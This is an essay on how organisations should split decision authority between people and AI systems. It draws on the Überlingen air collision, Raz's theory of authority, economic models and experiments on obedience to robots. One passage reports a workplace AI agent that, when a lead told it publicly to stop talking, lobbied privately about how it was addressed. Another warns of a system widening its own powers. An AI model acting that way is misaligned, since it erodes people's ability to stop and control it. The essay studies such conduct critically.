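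### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed near the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also handling a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his direct telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him.

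Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". The Tupolev's crew had already been discussing the other aircraft on their display for more than a minute.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. He should have given this order at least a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. Before the controller had finished speaking, the Tupolev's commander, an instructor, told the pilot at the controls to descend.

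Thirty-six seconds before the collision, just as the Tupolev's pilot was pushing the control column forward, the resolution advisories sounded. The Tupolev's advisory was to climb and the Boeing's was to descend. The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend.

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the advisory: "It says 'climb'." The commander answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The copilot asked, "Descend?" With 30 seconds left, the pilot pulled back on the column, and the descent briefly stopped getting steeper.

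A second later the controller, who had received no reply, repeated his order. The commander acknowledged it and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller then said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was actually at ten o'clock, to the left.

Twenty-two seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew received an advisory to descend faster, and did so. At 13 seconds they reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and didn't hear them. At 8 seconds the Tupolev's advisory strengthened to "increase climb" while the aircraft was still descending, and its copilot repeated that the advisory was to climb.

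In the last two seconds, the Boeing's crew pushed their column fully forward and the Tupolev's pilot pulled his back. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

### Who was in a position to know better

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. The Tupolev's commander had only seconds, in the dark, to judge whether to ignore the machine. An air traffic controller was urgently telling him to descend and gave him wrong information about where the other aircraft was. The BFU thought it understandable that he considered his decision correct. He may not have known that the other crew would normally get the opposite advisory.

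The Tupolev's manual didn't settle the question either. It described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and the response to a climb advisory as a recommendation, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but added that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This is about as favourable a case for following the machine as one could find, because the pilot had no reliable way to tell when he shouldn't follow it.

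Russia disagreed with part of this account. In a statement published with the report's appendices (headed *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*), it argued that the crew could not follow the advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. The recorded altitudes don't fit the claim about the crew's altitude. The Tupolev was near 36,000 feet when the first "climb" came, and it reached 35,500 almost 20 seconds later. The point about traffic above is better, because climbing towards another aircraft makes sense only if you know that its crew is descending.

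The recorded altitudes also complicate the usual lesson of the accident. The Tupolev had descended more than 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing's crew had ignored their advisory and stayed level. The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Part of the case for obeying TCAS is therefore that both crews need to follow the same source, regardless of which source is more accurate. A rule that always favoured the controller might also have prevented the collision that night.

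The timing of TCAS's orders is a reason to follow it over the controller. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only when normal separation has failed or is about to. Controllers keep aircraft apart almost all the time, but that record comes from situations with no advisory, so it is a poor guide to who is right once one has sounded. TCAS also had more recent information. The controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and when he said the other traffic was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already left that height.

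The system also had a weakness. It could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite of what they were advised, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending almost together, so the system did not reverse its advisories. Engineers had already developed a modification that, according to Eurocontrol's analysis, would have triggered a reversal in time to save both aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it. The Boeing's pilots responded correctly to every advisory they received, but died because the other crew did not follow theirs.

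### The near miss over Japan and the rule that followed

Something very similar had happened 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, and flight 958, a DC-10, were on crossing courses south-west of Tokyo. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller trying to resolve the conflict ordered flight 907, instead of flight 958, to descend. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) describes how the 747's warning system then prompted its pilot to climb, but he kept descending. The DC-10's crew also descended, following their own system's advisory.

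The aircraft missed each other in daylight, with 677 people on board the two. The incident injured 88 passengers and 12 crew on the 747. Fullbrook (2002) put the distance between the aircraft at 10 metres, while other accounts put it at about 135. As at Überlingen, one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the machine. The controller gave his order by mistake, and a crew relying only on his voice could not have known that.

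Fullbrook reported that Japanese investigators wanted international rules to put the system's orders above the controller's, but by then the collision over Überlingen had happened. The rules in force gave pilots mixed guidance. One document from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the standards, protected pilots' freedom to use their "best judgement and full authority", while another warned them not to manoeuvre against an advisory. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that the agency require pilots to obey advisories whatever the controller had said.

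The organisation changed its rules in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. When the danger has passed, the pilot goes back to following the controller. The machine therefore has priority only over the avoidance manoeuvre, and only for a minute or so.

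### Raz on when authority is justified

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority fits this rule well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that one party normally has legitimate authority over another if following the first's directives would help the second act better on reasons that already apply to her. A pilot already has every reason to avoid hitting another aircraft. If she does that more reliably by obeying TCAS advisories than by working out her own escape, the advisories have legitimate authority over her, whether or not TCAS outranks her.

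Raz also held that an authority's directive replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons, whereas ordinary advice only adds to it. If the pilot reconsiders every advisory and obeys only the ones she would have chosen anyway, she gains nothing from having the system and loses time. The BFU made much the same point when it warned that checking an advisory with the controller would defeat the advisory's purpose.

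This view still allows people to reject orders that are clearly wrong. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds a long column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, you can tell that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny. A loader can similarly reject an order to put 40 tonnes on a lorry built for 20 without recalculating the night's routes. But he can't reject an order because he suspects that a different sequence would save ten minutes, since that would mean redoing the calculation that the system is supposed to do better.

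On this view, authority also varies with the person and the subject. A new shift manager might have good reason to follow the dispatch system on nearly everything, while a manager who has known the customers for 20 years might have reason to follow it only on traffic.

It is less clear that a machine can hold authority of this kind. The test is whether people do better by following the directive, whatever sort of thing gives it. But Raz thought that an authoritative directive must at least present someone's view of what its subjects ought to do, and TCAS has no views. It may be more like an altimeter, which a sensible pilot relies on but has no duty to obey.

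I think Raz could better answer that the authority belongs to whoever tells people to follow the machine. Aviation regulators have a view about what pilots should do when an advisory sounds, and the machine determines whether that means climbing or descending in a given case. This fits Überlingen, where the advisories were sound but the rules about obeying them were unclear. Similarly, if the company in the warehouse dispute has ordered staff to follow the dispatch system, a loader who puts A first is obeying the company's managers over the shift manager. The loader then needs to ask whether those managers had good grounds for trusting the system with this decision.

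### How far the aviation case extends

TCAS and the controller's instructions were both meant to keep two aircraft apart, but the pilots had only seconds to act, so they had to obey one or the other. A shift manager can often spend five minutes finding out why the system recommends lorry A, and a phone call may supply the missing fact. When there is time to investigate, finding out why the two disagree is often better than following the more reliable party.

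Aviation authorities had also certified the system on both aircraft, and its logic was fixed. Eurocontrol could therefore replay the encounter and establish what the system would have done if the crews had acted differently. Engineers can also estimate how often a fixed program fails by running many simulated encounters. A company may have no comparable evidence about its dispatch software. The vendor may change the underlying model every few months, so that last year's record is in effect that of a different system.

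The record may be hard to establish. Further tests can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but if the crew loads A and the delivery is late, nobody sees what would have happened with B. A claim that the system is right 90% of the time might rest on little more than the vendor's own simulations. The off-switch game showed how an overconfident machine can misjudge when to defer, and a company that accepts an inflated accuracy figure can misjudge when the machine should defer for the same reason.

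TCAS also leaves routine decisions to people, whereas a dispatch system may decide every load. An automatic brake on a forklift is a much closer match to TCAS. It has one purpose, it acts when there is no time to talk, and engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone relies on it.

The need for coordination does carry over. If the system has given lorry A an unloading slot at a depot 300 kilometres away, a manager who sends B first may leave another crew waiting at an empty dock. Like the Tupolev's commander, she can't see the order the other side has received. She therefore has good reason to follow the shared plan, or at least to change it openly in the system, even if her local judgement is as good as the machine's.

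### When the dispute is about goals

The claim that the AI is right 90% of the time depends on what counts as right. Suppose the company scores the same 100 nights in two ways. The system makes the right choice on 90 nights and the manager on 80 if the measure is punctuality, but the system is right on 70 and the manager on 85 if the measure is whether important customers stay with the company. Which of them is more reliable depends on what the company wants, and scoring more nights on either measure won't settle that.

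Supporters can reply that the company should choose its goal first and then follow whoever is better at achieving it. That works for many disputes, including some that only look like conflicts of values. A manager who says she cares about customers, for example, may be wrong about what keeps them. But supporters who give this reply concede that somebody has to set the goal on grounds other than accuracy. They also assume that the goal is clear before the disagreement starts. The company may never have decided how many late deliveries it would accept to keep an anxious customer who calls in the evening.

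Medicine has the same limit. Later tests can confirm a diagnosis, but the right treatment can depend partly on how the patient feels about risk. For example, a frail patient may have to decide whether to have an operation that could give her five more years or kill her next week. Michigan Public reports that the OpenAI model also excelled at decisions about managing patients' care, but any score for such decisions needs a standard of good care, and a particular patient may not share it.

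Raz, too, restricted his account to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. The order of two lorries is surely such a matter, but whether a worker gives up a weekend with her family for overtime probably isn't. Even if an AI could predict with 95% accuracy which workers would later wish they had taken the shift, it wouldn't be entitled to accept for them.

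## The view that authority should be divided in advance

On the third view, the organisation should settle beforehand who decides which kind of question, and neither the supervisor nor the AI should win every dispute. A loader shouldn't have to work out which of them is more reliable while two lorries wait. Which lorry goes first and whether a worker gets the weekend off can both come up on one shift, and it would be odd to give the same party the final say on both.

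On this view, who decides depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is, and who has the relevant information. The dispatch system decides the loading order on an ordinary night, because a poor order does little harm and the system has the traffic reports and the unloading slots at other depots. People on the dock decide whether a load is safe, because they can see if a pallet has split. The shift manager decides exceptions, such as a customer's emergency.

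These considerations can conflict. High stakes usually favour giving a person the final say, because someone has to answer for the result, but a forklift's automatic brake has to act before anyone can think. When there will be no time to deliberate, the organisation has to settle who has authority when it writes the rule, as aviation did when it put collision avoidance advisories above air traffic controllers' instructions.

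Authority can also be divided more finely than by topic. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats authority as specific to each action, so someone may be allowed to propose an action but not approve it, or to stop it but not redirect it. The warehouse could let the system issue the loading order, let only the shift manager change it, and let any loader stop a load that looks dangerous. It can give many people the power to stop a load because a lorry delayed ten minutes can usually still leave that night.

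Under these rules the crew loads A unless the manager declares an exception. If she does, she enters it in the system, which then issues "B first", so the crew receives only one order. This keeps most of what Fayol wanted from unity of command, with one superior for each question instead of one for each worker. Dividing authority this way can also improve results. In the earlier example, the crew did best by following the manager on nights when a customer had called and the system on all others. A rule telling them to do so would achieve that gain without requiring anyone on the dock to estimate accuracy, though on some nights it will still favour the wrong party.

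### Why a firm might leave the decision to the less accurate party

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows why it can be a mistake to give each kind of decision to whoever makes it better. The paper adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to a firm with one human employee and one AI.

In the warehouse example, the firm first gives the final decision to either the shift manager or the dispatch system. The manager then chooses how hard to look for a good loading plan. She finds one with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. The system finds one with probability E, and its search involves no effort. The one without the final decision reports what it has found. The one in charge then chooses a plan, using the other's if it has found none itself.

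The system's plan is worth B to the firm. The manager's favourite is worth slightly less, αB, because her aims differ a little from the firm's. She herself gains b from her own favourite but only βb from the system's plan, where β, like α, is at most 1. If she decides, the firm can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

and if the system decides, it can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

For any given e, the firm does at least as well with the system in charge, because the firm gets B instead of αB when both have found a plan. But e depends on who is in charge. When the manager decides, any plan she finds goes ahead, so finding one is worth (1 − Eβ)b to her. When the system decides, her plan matters only if the system has found nothing, so finding one is worth (1 − E)b. She therefore tries less hard, and Athey and colleagues say she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

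Suppose that E = 0.8, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = 1, and that her effort costs her ⅔e². (These numbers are invented.) She works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it gained her, which happens at e = 0.45 if she is in charge and at e = 0.15 if the system is. With the manager in charge, the firm gets

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.845

times B, and with the system in charge it gets

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.827

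times B. So the firm should leave the decision with her, although she finds a good plan only 45% of the time, the system finds one 80% of the time, and hers is worth less when she does find it. If she had kept trying just as hard under the system, the firm would have got 0.881B and should have put the system in charge. The whole case for her authority here comes from its effect on her effort.

That case is weaker if the manager likes the system's plans nearly as much as her own, because being in charge would then give her little extra reason to work. The firm should also choose the AI once E is at least as large as α, however much authority motivates her. With these figures, the AI becomes the better choice at E = 0.875, slightly below α.

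More strangely, the model implies that a firm may gain from a worse AI. Athey and colleagues describe an "unreliable" AI, which the firm deliberately makes less accurate than it could be so that staff stay alert, and an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations staff dislike so much that they work to avoid them. In an interview with Miller (2020), Athey gave the example of hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. An unbiased AI would recommend other candidates, and managers who still had the final decision might read every application in order to argue for their favourites. The firm would get more effort from its managers, but its hiring would stay biased. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce the bias but leave the managers bored. The model also leaves out customers and drivers, who would bear some of the harm from software that a firm had made worse on purpose.

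Giving people authority may not be enough to make them use their own judgment. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people who make the final decision but can save effort by accepting the AI's answer. They may rationally accept it even when their own answer would be more accurate, if the improvement isn't worth the effort, so the paper proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon, that a stronger AI can make it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant. A firm that reserves exceptions for the shift manager may therefore also have to pay her for handling them well.

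### Experiments on sharing decisions

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested how much say people should have over who does what. They recruited 24 people around a university campus to assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch and inspect each of eight kits of parts and then build it, but the robot could only fetch. Each participant tried three arrangements: assigning every task, choosing only their own tasks and leaving the robot to divide the rest, and letting the robot assign everything. In all three, the robot worked out the order of the tasks.

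Planning took 315 seconds on average when the participant assigned everything, 108 when the participant and the robot shared the job, and 30 when the robot did it alone. Assembly then took 582, 564 and 520 seconds respectively. In total, the team needed about 15 minutes under human control, 11 under shared control and 9 under robot control.

Participants most wanted to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, though Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like shared control best. One disagreed, writing that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others suggested an arrangement that the experiment had not included, close to the rule for the warehouse, in which the robot would assign the work but people could override it when they felt bored or overwhelmed.

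A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader who appeared to plan with pen and paper, while the same scheduling software secretly produced the plans. Planning was again quickest when the co-leader did all of it, but participants' ratings depended much less on who was in charge. People may have been willing to give up the planning more because they thought a robot would be good at it than because they disliked doing it.

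These results support letting the system decide the ordinary loading order. They are less informative about exceptions, because the software knew how long each person took over each task and no participant was getting calls from worried customers. Participants also planned for the whole team only once, so practice might have narrowed the gap. They took orders from the robot for only a quarter of an hour, and might enjoy it less over a year.

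Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong ran an experiment with 161 participants to study when people should first be allowed to overrule an AI. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) describes the experiment, and Ma explained its design in HRD's *AI made better with a human touch*. Participants played a production manager who used an algorithm to help match output to an unknown level of demand. One group could override the algorithm from the start. The other had to follow it for the first half and could override it after that.

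The group with early freedom learned much more about the task, and incentive pay increased the benefit. Ma explains that people who could see the algorithm's flaws but do nothing about them became preoccupied with them. Ma also concluded that people need the power to make the final decision. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it compared getting the power early with getting it late, and both groups had it by the second half.

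The result does show a problem with letting the dispatch system make all the loading decisions on ordinary nights and reserving the exceptions for the shift manager. A new manager may never learn enough about loading to deal with those exceptions. A firm could let new managers overrule the system on ordinary nights for their first few months, and accept that some loads will be worse.

But freedom doesn't always lead people to learn. *Does Autonomy Make People Try Less Hard?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an online experiment in which people made predictions with an AI's advice. Those who could choose how much weight to give the advice tended to stay near the weight they started with. Perhaps people use their freedom to learn only if they have a reason to revisit their choices, which would fit the finding that incentive pay helped in Ma's experiment. This is a guess,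 because the tasks in the two experiments were different.

### Disagreements that the rules did not foresee

Suppose lorry B is carrying medicine, the police have asked for lorry A to leave early, and the rules cover neither situation. The usual procedure is to escalate, which here means phoning the operations director. Escalation suits a conflict of goals, because the director can rank them and the shift manager may not be entitled to. It is worse for questions of fact, since the director knows less about the loading bay than either party to the disagreement. It also takes time, and a director who was called about every disagreement would soon stop thinking about them. The rules therefore have to specify what the crew does if nobody answers within, say, ten minutes.

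A different procedure brings in another person at the same level. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from the idea that two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can give each other reasons. A diagnostic AI may be accurate without being able to do that. The doctor in charge must then either adopt a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain why. Under their proposed "rule of disagreement", she goes ahead if the AI's diagnosis is close enough to hers and must otherwise ask a second doctor.

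Language models can now write out reasons for a diagnosis, which weakens the premise, though a persuasive explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. But the rule doesn't depend entirely on that premise, because a second opinion can also improve accuracy. In the earlier warehouse example, the manager and the system were both right on 72 nights out of 100 and disagreed on 26. If a second manager, as accurate as the first and equally independent, settled the disagreements, he would get about 21 of them right. The crew would then load the right lorry on about 93 nights, compared with 90 if it always followed the system.

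The system is right in 69% of the disagreements, so the second manager helps only if he settles more than 69% of them correctly. He could easily fall short if both managers learned the job from the same person and make the same mistakes. The threshold also rises as the AI improves. If the system were right on 98 nights, it would be right in about 92% of the disagreements, and hardly anyone could do better without special knowledge of the case.

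The rule also has no effect on the two nights when the manager and the system are both wrong, because they agree. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, replied to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof is symmetrical. Agreement with an AI is especially weak evidence if the doctor has already seen its answer. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, foresaw that doctors might look at the machine's diagnosis first and fit their own to it, and suggested software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

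Asking more people won't resolve some disagreements. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to give none and watch closely, and the patient is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with such drugs. Clinical guidelines don't settle which is better. A second doctor would break the tie, but only by adding another view about how to weigh a clot against a bleed, and the patient has to live with the result. Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians should identify what kind of disagreement they have before choosing how to resolve it, and should allow for both sides being wrong or partly right. Similarly, a second manager on the dock can help with a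 doubtful traffic report but can't say how much the company values one customer.

An organisation can also give an AI the job of disagreeing. In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose an experiment comparing an AI that recommends decisions to managers with one that acts as devil's advocate, looking for weaknesses in their plans. They expect the devil's advocate to make managers think through more information, but with more mental effort. They have no results yet. In the warehouse, the manager would enter "B first" and the system would ask what happens to the crew waiting for A at the other depot. She would still decide. The question might reveal a missing fact in time for her to use it, but if the system challenged every order, she would learn to click past its questions.

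### When nobody has settled the AI's rank

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an organisation introduces an AI without settling these matters. Over five months, a large technology company put an AI agent into the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams. The agent could schedule meetings, file software bugs and message people without being asked. Qadri and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026.

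The participants disagreed about where the agent ranked. Some thought of it as a talkative intern or a failing apprentice and resented it telling them what to do. Others wanted it to push back, and one complained that an agent shouldn't be too deferential. A participant who had to share it said, "imagine you have an intern, but there's nine people on the team" giving it directions. The same person had asked the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant could not tell where, if anywhere, it had recorded the request. If nine people direct an agent this way, none of them can know which of the others' orders are still in force.

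In another team, an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking. The agent messaged the lead privately, asking to get such feedback in private. A colleague found this impressive. But if people should always be able to stop an AI, the agent's reply should not affect whether it stops, and a team that sees it as a colleague with feelings may hesitate to tell it to stop.

The agent's uncertain role also made it unclear which people were responsible for what. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, as if fixing them were an executive's job. One participant said that when the agent reacted to requests for help in the chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing. Even a rule the designers had written down could fail. Teams had to list the people the agent could message privately, but one participant didn't remember anyone agreeing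 to it.

Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with a range of attitudes, so the interviews can't show how common these problems were. Eleven of the 17 interviewees were software engineers, and some of the paper's authors had built the agent, although the interviewers had not. Some of the problems arose because the agent misread jokes and brainstorming, which a clearer hierarchy would not fix. But the complaints about rank are different, because even a more capable agent would have had nine people directing it. Qadri and colleagues recommend that organisations give agents an explicit place in the hierarchy, set a clear chain of responsibility, and expand the agents' initially narrow powers as they earn trust.

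### Disputed and outdated boundaries

The main objection to dividing authority in advance is that it only moves the dispute to how a case should be classified. If the manager decides exceptions, she can call anything an exception, and the argument over A and B can become an argument over whether an anxious customer counts as an emergency. Whoever classifies the case in effect decides it, and no rulebook can avoid this entirely. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economics of incomplete contracts for the point that nobody can specify every contingency beforehand, so much depends on who controls whatever the agreement leaves out.

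A partial answer is to define the boundaries by things people can observe. A pilot doesn't have to judge whether a situation is serious enough for an advisory to take priority, because the advisory takes priority whenever it sounds. "If a customer on this list has phoned since six o'clock, the manager decides" is cruder than "the manager decides emergencies" and will miss some real emergencies, but the loader can check whether it applies. The people who do the work should help write such rules, because they know which cases the categories don't fit. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) includes two related measures of how a firm has allocated authority: workers' input into the boundaries of an AI's tasks, and whether the firm has a procedure for disagreements.

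The rules also need a default for cases they don't cover. If the manager decides those cases and has to record her reasons, the crew still receives one order and the company can see which gaps recur. She may abuse this power, but the company can challenge 40 claimed emergencies in a month more easily if they are on record.

The boundaries also go out of date. In the example based on Athey and colleagues' model, one software update could improve the system enough that the firm should put it in charge. The loss from delay may be small at first. If the system found a good plan 90% of the time, the firm would get 0.900B with the manager in charge and 0.907B with the system in charge. At 95%, the gap would be about three times as large. A firm that never revised its rules would lose more with each improvement. It could also lose by leaving the system in charge after an update made it worse.

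*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting the AI's authority continuously as evidence about the AI comes in, instead of fixing it beforehand. That would keep the division current, but loaders could have to ask each evening who decides the loading order, and avoiding that is much of the reason for dividing authority in advance. Reviewing the rules every few months, and after any major software change, seems a better compromise. The company could first let the system decide loads on quiet nights, compare the results, and then extend its authority to busy ones.

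An AI's success at one task should count for little when the company decides whether to give it authority over another. One of Qadri and colleagues' participants pointed out that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, a combination rarely found in people. A new employee who plans routes brilliantly can probably also tell when a customer is joking. A dispatch system's skill at planning routes is weaker evidence of its other abilities, so earning authority over routes should not also give it authority over overtime.

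Someone also needs the authority to change the boundaries. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats changing an authorisation rule as another action for which an organisation must assign authority. If the dispatch system could widen its own powers whenever its figures showed it was doing well, an overconfident system would end up deciding more and more. The company can let the system propose a change and present the evidence, but a person who can check that evidence independently should decide. The shift manager isn't ideal for this either, since she would lose authority if the change were made.

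## Whether people obey a machine's orders as they obey a person's

A rule about who prevails works only if the people on the dock follow it. If the company gives the shift manager the last word but the crew does whatever the screen shows, the system decides in practice. If the company tells the crew to follow the system because it is more reliable, the rule fails when the crew won't take orders from a machine. The Tupolev's commander, for example, followed the controller rather than a correct automated advisory. Dividing authority in advance may be the hardest rule for people to follow, because the crew has to obey the system about the ordinary loading order and the manager about exceptions, sometimes within the same hour.

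Psychologists and roboticists have run a fair number of experiments on obedience to machines. In most, each participant takes orders from a person or a machine but not both, so the results show how readily people obey a machine when nobody contradicts it.

### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, tested obedience with a tedious task. At the University of Manitoba, they asked people to rename computer files by hand, changing the ending from .jpg to .png. The sets grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. The researchers told participants that they needed examples to train machine learning systems. They also said, twice in speech and once in writing, that participants could leave whenever they felt they had done enough.

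The experiment's real purpose was to see what people did when somebody pressed them to stay. Two of the researchers describe it in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Half the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and half under Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. When a participant tried to quit, the man or the robot replied, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the replies became firmer, up to "The experiment requires that you continue", after which the session ended. The researchers adapted the method from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks.

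When the actor gave the orders, 86% of participants kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when the robot gave them. Participants argued with the robot, proposed compromises and pointed out that they were free to leave, and many then carried on renaming files. The researchers had expected people to more or less ignore the robot. Some participants who had kept obeying it said afterwards that it might have been broken.

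These people may not have been obeying the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that participants may shift the authority from the robot to a person. Human researchers had explained the task and put the robot in charge, so participants who stayed may have been obeying them. A loader who follows the dispatch screen might likewise be obeying the company that installed it. This matters only when the shift manager contradicts the screen, because the loader then has to guess which order the company would support.

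In a follow-up, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues compared Nao with machines that looked nothing like a person. A disc-shaped robot got 38% of participants to keep going and a computer server got 50%. They found no effect of the machine's body, or of whether participants thought it was acting on its own, and suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. If so, staff could obey a plain dispatch screen as readily as a humanoid robot, provided they think it has the right to give orders.

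Maj, Grzyb and colleagues repeated the file-renaming task in Poland with a human experimenter and Pepper, another humanoid robot, in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (*Cognition, Technology & Work*, January 2025). This time the supervisor spoke up whenever a participant showed reluctance, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds. Seventy-five percent of participants obeyed the person and 63 percent obeyed the robot, a gap of 12 points compared with 40 in Manitoba.

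The amount of work fell more sharply than obedience did. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants renamed an average of 355 files under the person and 224 under the robot, or 37% fewer, and the average time per file was 23 seconds under the person and 82 under the robot. The 82-second average can't have been the typical pace, since 224 files at that rate would take more than five hours. Perhaps a few people who had almost stopped working pulled it up. ScienceBlog's *Robot Bosses Get Less Respect and Lower Results, Study Finds* uses the averages per file to describe the task as taking nearly four times as long, but the file counts are a better guide to how much work a firm would lose.

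So people may stay at a task because a machine tells them to, but do much less of it than they would for a person. A crew might load A first, as the system ordered, but take 20 minutes longer than if the manager had given the order. A company that recorded only whether the crew obeyed would miss the delay.

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) found a wider gap when a person or a robot asked participants to keep practising a visual search task. In one study, civilians continued for 21.5 minutes on average when a person asked and for less than 10 when a robot did. In a second study, military cadets continued for about 28 minutes for a person and between 8 and 11 for a robot. Military training evidently hadn't made the cadets much more willing to take orders from a machine.

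### Orders to harm someone else

Renaming files inconveniences only the person doing it. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used Milgram's original task. A professor or a robot told participants to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. Each group had 20 participants, and 90% of each continued to the end.

This is weak evidence that people obey robots as readily as professors. When nearly everyone obeys, a difference is hard to detect, and with 20 people in each group, a gap of 12 percentage points would be two or three people. The experiment is better evidence that a robot can get people to do something harmful, at least if they believed the shocks were real.

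Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, used much larger samples and an order that could plausibly come up in an office. Their four online experiments had 1,701 participants in total.

In one experiment with 491 people, each participant played an HR officer at a firm that had to cut pay. Jamie Williams, an employee, was a 28-year-old single parent who earned $38,500 a year. The participant proposed a cut of up to $5,000 to Jamie's salary. A supervisor, who in the scenario controlled the participant's pay rises and promotions, then told the participant to cut it by $4,151 because a single parent would probably miss more days than other employees. The supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, or CompNet, an AI program. The participant then made a final proposal.

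Lanz and colleagues measured how far people moved from their own figure towards the supervisor's:

(final cut − first cut) / (ordered cut − first cut)

A score of 0 means the order changed nothing, and 1 means full compliance. The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor, Alex Davie, and 0.24 for the AI, CompNet. At those averages, someone who first proposed $1,000 would raise it to about $1,977 under Davie and $1,756 under CompNet.

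The gap also appeared when participants thought real money was at stake. In another experiment, 320 people each recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner. A human or AI supervisor then told them to recommend only 8 cents, on the grounds that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted. The average score was 0.40 for the human and 0.29 for the AI, so a person who first recommended 50 cents would have dropped to about 33 cents for the human and 38 cents for the AI. The partner's profile was fictitious, and the researchers paid everyone the same bonus.

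Lanz and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived mind, which is how much people think a supervisor can plan ahead and feel emotions such as empathy. Participants rated the AI lower on this, and those who rated their supervisor higher complied more. The other two experiments tested this explanation by varying the description of the supervisor.

In an experiment with 447 people, a human supervisor known for empathy and foresight scored 0.42. One who lacked both scored 0.26, about the same as the AI's 0.27. This fits the explanation based on perceived mind. But in an experiment with 443 people, an AI that could supposedly feel emotions scored 0.27, the same as a basic one, although participants credited it with more of a mind. The human in that experiment scored 0.37. Lanz and colleagues suggest that people may also blame a more humanlike AI more for an immoral order, which would cancel out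 the gain, but they didn't test this. So far, perceived mind better explains differences in obedience between human supervisors than the difference between humans and AI.

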